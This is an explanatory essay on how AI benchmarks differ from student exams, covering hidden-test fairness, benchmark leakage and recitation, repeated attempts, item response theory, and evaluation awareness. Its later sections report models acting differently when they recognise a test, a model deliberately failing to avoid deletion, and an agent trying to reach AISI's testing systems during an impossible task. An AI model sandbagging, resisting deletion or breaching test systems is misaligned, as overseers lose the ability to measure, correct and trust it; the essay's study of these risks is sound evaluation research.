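These experiments used general scoring models instead of rubrics, so their numbers don't apply to rubrics. Training on a rubric with specific, well-chosen criteria may improve quality for longer. But the rubric's score can't show when quality stops rising, so developers need a separate measure that they don't train on, such as having experts compare whole answers without seeing the rubric.

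### When a hidden criterion is fair

A hidden criterion is fair only if a competent person could infer it from the task. A programmer writing a function that reads files should expect some of them to be empty, so a hidden test with an empty file is fair, but one that requires the function to be called `get_annotation` is unfair. The chorale task falls in between. A musician would know to keep each part within a singer's range but couldn't infer the exact limits, so either the test should accept any reasonable limits or the task should state the exact ones.

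Before releasing a benchmark, an evaluator can check whether its hidden tests reject correct solutions. Several competent people each write a solution from the task description alone, and others judge whether the solutions are correct. If the tests reject a correct one, the evaluator changes the tests or adds the missing requirement to the description. This takes more work than reusing tests from an existing project, but OpenAI's audits of two popular benchmarks show that hidden tests can reject correct solutions when nobody checks them thoroughly. For work marked by rubric, the evaluator can publish the qualities that count and keep the specific points secret, as English exam boards do before an exam.

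Even a fair criterion works only while it stays hidden. Training a model on the tasks can gradually reveal the criterion even if the tests never leak, so evaluators need new tasks as well as secret tests.

Unfair tasks can still be useful for finding contamination. If no competent programmer could infer a requirement, a model that meets it has either guessed well or seen the answer. OpenAI suspected contamination in GPT-5.2 for this reason. An evaluator could leave such tasks out of the score but keep a few to check for contamination. One pass might be luck, but a model that passed most of them would almost certainly have seen the benchmark.

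## How AI models differ from students as test takers

Sometimes no trap is needed to show that a model has seen a benchmark, because the model recites it. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* describes a check on four *base models*, which have learned to continue text but not yet to hold a conversation. The researchers gave each model some solved examples from a benchmark and one new question, then let it keep writing after it answered. Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base often went on to write other questions and answers from the same benchmark that were not in its input. After answering one problem from HumanEval, a set of 164 short programming tasks, it produced the next four in their original order, including the misspelling "examble".

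### Reciting a test set

A model that can imitate a benchmark's style might produce something similar to a real question by chance, so the researchers used a strict matching rule. They counted an item as leaked only if the model produced the complete question, any answer options or background text, and the reference answer. They ignored differences in capitalization and spacing but did not accept paraphrases. For a programming task, the model had to reproduce the benchmark's own solution, so a different working program did not count.

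The researchers then rescored each model on 20 benchmarks, giving no credit for leaked items but keeping them in the total.

| Base model | HumanEval leaked | GSM8K leaked | Average score | Average after rescoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERNIE-5.5-Flash | 96.3% | 80.1% | 85.17 | 68.55 |
| MiMo-V2.5 | 73.8% | 4.4% | 80.01 | 75.03 |
| Hy3-preview | 6.7% | 5.1% | 79.86 | 78.55 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 9.1% | 0.8% | 77.95 | 76.48 |

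ERNIE fell from first place to last. MiMo lost 5 points, mainly on programming, and the other two lost about 1.5 points or less.

The recitations are very strong evidence that ERNIE's training data contained these benchmarks, but the rescoring exaggerates how much this raised its scores. ERNIE's GSM8K score fell from 91.21% to 17.21%. Since 19.9% of the problems had not leaked, it must have solved about 86% of them (17.21 / 19.9), compared with about 92% of the leaked ones. If the two groups were equally hard and the model had seen only the leaked problems, leakage would have raised its GSM8K score by about 5 points, not 74. On HumanEval, it solved all six tasks it did not recite.

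However, the model may also have memorized problems that the strict rule missed. HumanEval+ uses HumanEval's problems with more thorough tests, yet by the same rule ERNIE recited only 6.1% of HumanEval+, probably because the reference solutions differ. The rescoring therefore removes too much credit for some items and too little for others. It shows how much of ERNIE's score comes from questions the model had seen, but not that ERNIE is the weakest of the four. A better comparison would use new questions, as GSM1k did.

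### One leak and many copies

Even a careful developer may not know whether a benchmark has leaked into a model's training data. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* notes that modern training datasets are so large that it has become hard to verify they contain no test data. Searching for exact copies of test questions misses translations and paraphrases, and outsiders usually can't search the data at all.

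When GRE questions appeared on websites in 2002, they helped only the people who read them. If a benchmark enters a model's training data, the leak carries over to every copy of that model and every model that other developers build from it. A research group that has never used the GSM8K test questions might train ERNIE further on mathematics and mistake a higher GSM8K score for better mathematical ability, when the new training has mainly made the model better at recalling leaked answers.

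### The effect of many attempts

Models can also attempt a question many times at little cost. If a model has probability *p* of solving a task on each try, and the tries are independent, the probability that at least one of *k* tries succeeds is

1 − (1 − p)^k

With a 30% chance per try, ten tries succeed at least once 97% of the time. The chance that all ten succeed is much smaller:

| Tries | At least one succeeds | All succeed |
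|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 30% |
| 3 | 66% | 2.7% |
| 5 | 83% | 0.24% |
| 10 | 97% | 0.0006% |

Both columns describe the same model. The middle one matters to a mathematician who can check ten proposed proofs by computer and keep one that works, while the last matters more to a company that lets the model answer customers unsupervised.

A model's repeated tries at the same task are rarely independent. If a model always solves 30% of the tasks on a benchmark and never solves the rest, it averages 30% per try, but it still solves only 30% of them when given ten tries at each. Evaluators have to measure the benefit of extra tries instead of calculating it from the average.

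Developers can inflate a model's score by running a test several times and reporting the best result, even if each run allows only one try per question. Suppose a model's total score varies between runs with a standard deviation of 2 points. The best of ten runs will be about 3 points above the model's true average, enough to change its place in a close ranking. Students can retake many exams too, but each retake takes time and money, and testing agencies often limit the number. A benchmark's rules can also limit the benefit of repeated runs by fixing their number in advance and requiring developers to report the average.

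### Few test takers, many of them related

Psychologists developed item response theory for exams taken by many separate people. The theory assumes *local independence*, which Peh and colleagues define to mean that once we know a person's ability, their answer to one question doesn't help us predict their answer to another. Leaked benchmarks break this assumption, because a model that has memorized one HumanEval problem has probably memorized the next one too.

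The number of test takers limits how accurately an evaluator can estimate a question's difficulty. In the model used earlier, with α set to 1 and no guessing, the standard error of the difficulty β is at best about

2 / √N

where N is the number of test takers. This best case assumes that everyone's ability is already known and that each person has an even chance of answering correctly.

| Test takers | Smallest standard error of β |
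|---|---|
| 12 | 0.58 |
| 50 | 0.28 |
| 192 | 0.14 |
| 1,000 | 0.06 |

In the earlier example about predicting difficulty, one extra reasoning step added 0.4 to β, a difference too small for an evaluator to detect reliably with 12 test takers. *Joint Estimation of Abilities and Item Parameters for Large Language Models* (2026) also found in simulations that the error shrinks with the square root of the number of test takers, so halving it takes four times as many.

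A study of AI benchmarks may have only a dozen test takers. *Lost in Benchmarks?* (Zhou, Huang and colleagues, 2026) analysed 41,871 items from 11 benchmarks using the answers of 12 language models. If each answer is either right or wrong, 12 models can produce only 2¹² = 4,096 different patterns of answers to an item. On average, at least ten items must share each pattern, and the answers alone can't distinguish items with the same pattern.

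Related models provide less information than their number suggests, because two versions of the same model, or two models trained on much the same text, tend to make the same mistakes. Suppose an evaluator tests 192 models from 24 families of eight, and answers to a question within a family have a correlation of 0.5 after allowing for ability. A standard formula from survey statistics gives the effective sample size as 192 divided by 1 + (8 − 1) × 0.5 = 4.5. The 192 models therefore provide about as much information as 43 unrelated ones, and the smallest standard error rises from 0.14 to about 0.3.

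Jiang, Kwon and colleagues (2026), in *Can We Trust Item Response Theory for AI Evaluation?*, tested how much these differences matter. They generated artificial answers from realistic item statistics and ability levels taken from six benchmarks. Because they had set the true abilities and difficulties, they could check whether four common estimation methods recovered them under 18,000 sets of conditions. The traditional methods could be too slow for large benchmarks. Faster methods could give unreliable rankings and item statistics when there were few models or when the models' abilities did not follow a bell curve. Both conditions are common in AI evaluation, where several leading models may be close together and far ahead of the rest.

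### Evidence that the statistical models work

The theory has nevertheless predicted benchmark scores well. In a trial by Truong and colleagues with 172 language models and 22 benchmarks, adaptive tests using 1% to 18% of the items came within 2% of the models' full scores. About a tenth of the usual testing was enough to put all 172 models in nearly the right order. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* similarly reports that 1% to 3% of the questions predicted the performance of 192 models on eight safety benchmarks.

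One reason for this success is that models that do well on one benchmark tend to do well on others. Truong and colleagues cite a study of 591 language models in which a single general factor accounted for 66% of the variation in scores across benchmarks. With a common factor this strong, even a rough method can rank models well.

More complex versions of item response theory don't always work better. *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?* (2026) used three versions to choose small sets of informative questions, then compared models' scores on those sets with their full scores. The simplest version estimates only each question's difficulty. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge in many subjects, scores on its sets differed from full scores by about 9 or 10 points on average, and the error was no larger for models whose answers hadn't been used to choose the questions.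 The other two versions also estimate how sharply a question separates strong from weak models, and scores on their sets were too high by an average of 10 and 18 points. Questions that separate models sharply may not be typical of the benchmark, so a percentage score on them can be misleading.

The successes and the warnings are compatible, because ranking 172 models of widely varying ability requires much less accurate item statistics than judging one question or separating two models of similar ability. Accurate score predictions also don't show that a benchmark is free of gaming. If most models have memorized it, an evaluator can predict a new model's score and still learn little about its ability.

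Evaluators could check some of the assumptions with standard tools. *Differential item functioning* occurs when people of equal ability from different groups have different chances of answering a question correctly. For example, a coding question might be easier for models from one company because its training data included the project the question came from. Truong and colleagues wrote in April 2026 that no study had yet checked for differential item functioning between model families, or tested local independence within benchmarks, although the necessary data and software were available.

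Models also make different mistakes from students. Truong and colleagues describe an attempt to have language models imitate undergraduates learning to program in C++. The best model's simulated students matched the real students' abilities only weakly (a correlation of about 0.36), because models trained mostly on correct code were poor at making beginners' errors. The correlation was much higher, 0.93, for simulated reading tests. An evaluator who wants to try out new exam questions on models instead of students therefore needs to check first that the models imitate students well on that kind of task.

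### Models that recognize a test

Students almost always know when they are taking a test. This does little harm if the test measures what they can do, since they need to know in order to try their best. It matters more when the test is meant to show how someone normally behaves, because a driver, for example, may keep to the speed limit only while the examiner is in the car. Many AI safety tests are of this second kind. One might check whether an agent respects a restriction when breaking it would make a task easier.

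Models have become better at recognizing when they are being tested, and their output doesn't always mention it. *Evaluation Awareness*, from the AI policy think tank IAPS, cites results showing that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 correctly identified tests 80% of the time, up from 72% for its predecessor, but disclosed this in only 2.3% of interactions, down from 11%. The UK government's AI Security Institute has found the same ability in newer models. In testing described in its *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), an early version of Claude Mythos 5.2 nearly always considered that it might be in a test. Chow's *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests* (2026) reports that Chinese models went from almost no such awareness to nearly the level of American ones within a few months.

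A model that recognizes a test may still behave as it would elsewhere. In the system card for Mythos 5.2, the safety report that accompanies the model, Anthropic tries to measure how strongly awareness of being tested affected the model's behaviour. An investigator uses tools that interpret the model's internal activity, and a judge scores the effect. Awareness appeared to shape a real choice in 43% of test conversations, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models (quoted in cheema, 2026, *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*). cheema objects that the card gives little idea of whether the model behaved better or worse as a result, or by how much. Without that information, a reader can't tell whether the safety results are too favourable or too harsh.

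In *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, OpenAI researchers Hsu and Arnesen (2026) compared six models' decisions in safety tests with similar decisions in real use. All six succeeded less often in the tests. The gap was largest for the models that most often misstated what the test was measuring. For instance, a model might mistake a warning for a puzzle to get around. In an experiment, telling models that they were in a test made no significant difference. Telling them the test's correct objective raised their success rate substantially, and telling them a wrong one lowered it.

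*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports a small experiment in which Claude Fable 5.2 was given a task with an obvious forbidden shortcut. The model took the shortcut in 34% of attempts, but in only 7% when the prompt began with a statement that the task was part of a benchmark measuring agent behaviour. The same statement barely affected the earlier Fable 5.1, whose rate went from 57% to 53%. Because Fable 5.2 was told what the benchmark measured as well as that it was being tested, the result fits Hsu and Arnesen's finding that the objective matters more than the mere fact of a test. The experiment used only one task, and peralice calls the work very tentative.

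A model may also do badly on a test of ability on purpose. IAPS describes a model that worked out the correct answers but deliberately failed the test to avoid deletion. Exam designers rarely have to consider this, because nearly all candidates want to pass. The possibility of deliberate failure makes a low score on a test of dangerous skills harder to interpret than a low score in mathematics.

Medical researchers sometimes send actors to real clinics without telling the doctors which patients are actors, because doctors may behave differently when they know they are being watched. Comparing a model's behavior in tests with its behavior in real use, as Hsu and Arnesen did, serves a similar purpose for AI, but it requires records of real conversations, which outside evaluators seldom have.

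### Answers found during the test

Many benchmarks let agents use the internet, because the real work would involve looking things up. An agent may then find the benchmark's questions and answers on a public website. This differs from contamination because the answers need not be in the training data. The GRE candidates of 2002 had to read the leaked questions before the exam, while an agent with a web browser can look for a benchmark's answers during the test.

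Evaluators can block the agent's internet access, but then they can't test research skills properly. They can also block sites known to publish the answers, or save every page the agent opens and have someone check the list. Private questions help as long as nobody posts them. None of these measures is complete, since an evaluator may not know every site that has copied a benchmark.

Some agents also try to obtain answers from the test itself. AISI built a monitor to detect cheating attempts in its evaluations, and it treats the counts as minimums because the monitor can miss cases. In one cybersecurity test that a setup mistake had made impossible, the model ran code on an outside internet service to try to reach AISI's testing systems, and set off a security alert. It did no damage and obtained no information. A student would more likely leave an impossible question blank or complain. Because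 an agent may try to reach the testing systems, test designers have to secure the whole computer system as well as the questions.

### What evaluators can do with a model

In other ways, models are much easier to test than students. An evaluator can erase a model's memory between runs, so one model can take every version of a test as if each were the first. Morley and colleagues, by contrast, had to divide their students among six versions.

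Models don't get tired or bored, so their tests can be much longer. A 60-question exam has a 95% margin of error of about 13 percentage points for someone who answers half the questions correctly. With 10,000 questions, the margin is about 1 point, if the questions are a fair sample of the construct. No school could give each pupil 10,000 questions, but a model can answer that many short ones in hours. Evaluators can therefore include many more audit items than the New York trials could.

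Old models also make a useful control group, as they did for GSM1k. A stored model's ability doesn't change, so it can provide the kind of baseline that the New York trials lacked. Developers can withdraw closed models, though, so this works reliably only when someone has saved the weights.

Researchers can also control what a model learns. Yu and colleagues trained versions of one model with and without the test questions to measure how much seeing the questions raised the score. The same experiment on students would require giving some of them the answers to a real exam.

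Many models also assign a probability to each option in a multiple-choice question, which provides more information than a right or wrong answer. *Joint Estimation of Abilities and Item Parameters for Large Language Models* found that these probabilities gave more precise estimates of item statistics than right-or-wrong scores from the same number of models. The added precision partly makes up for the shortage of test takers, but it doesn't make related models independent, and some developers don't release the probabilities.

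Interpretability tools like those Anthropic used on Mythos 5.2 let evaluators check a model's internal activity for signs that it has recognized a test, even when its answers show none. Examiners can't inspect a student's thoughts this way. The tools require access to the model's weights, and the results depend on whether the tools and the judge interpret the internal activity correctly.

Item statistics can also reveal that a model has changed. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* reports using patterns of answers to detect when a developer had altered the model behind a service. Exam boards face a similar problem when someone sits an exam in another person's place.

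### The Stanford roadmap's comparison

Truong and colleagues argue that educational testing and AI evaluation are formally the same problem. Both start from a table with a row for each test taker and a column for each question. Most cells are empty because no student takes every test and no evaluator runs every model on every benchmark. In both fields, the evaluator uses the same arithmetic to estimate each test taker's ability from the filled cells and predict the empty cells.

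The comparison extends to ability that changes over time. If θₜ is a test taker's ability at time *t*, the roadmap writes learning during a test as

θₜ₊₁ = L(θₜ, zₜ, yₜ)

where zₜ describes the question, yₜ is whether the answer was right, and L is a rule for how ability changes. A second rule covers changes between tests. If scores rise after feedback, it can be hard to tell which rule was responsible. The roadmap suggests mixing in some questions without feedback, so that the evaluator can see ability when the first rule isn't operating. An oral examiner who gives a model hints could do the same.

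Truong and colleagues consider contamination in AI evaluation and teaching to the test in schools the closest parallel, because in both cases exposure to the test's content raises the score. But this description doesn't distinguish drilling a type of question from memorizing particular questions, and the two call for different audits.

They see a looser parallel between a student who learns from feedback and a model that learns from examples in its prompt. The student may remember the lesson next week, but the model loses the benefit when the conversation ends because its stored numbers don't change. They also point out that models can change abruptly between versions. On one safety benchmark, GPT-3.5's estimated ability rose from −0.63 in January 2023 to 0.99 in June, then fell to 0.02 with the November update. If α is 1 and guessing plays no part, the chance of an acceptable answer to a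 question would have fallen from 50% for the June version to about 27% for the November one. Statistical models that assume gradual growth, as in pupils, could smooth out a fall like this.

When a language model marks the answers, the marker can change as well as the model being tested, so a rise in scores may come from a better test taker, a more generous marker, or both. Educational researchers have methods for estimating how strict each human marker is, but Truong and colleagues know of no systematic use of these methods for AI markers.

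Truong and colleagues say that their roadmap doesn't model deliberate gaming. In its equations, ability changes through learning, forgetting or further training, not because someone has optimized for the test. The roadmap is therefore a good argument for sharing statistical methods between the two fields, but a weaker one for assuming that a design that stopped teachers from gaming a test will also stop AI developers. Truong and colleagues describe borrowed methods as starting hypotheses that researchers still have to test in their own field.
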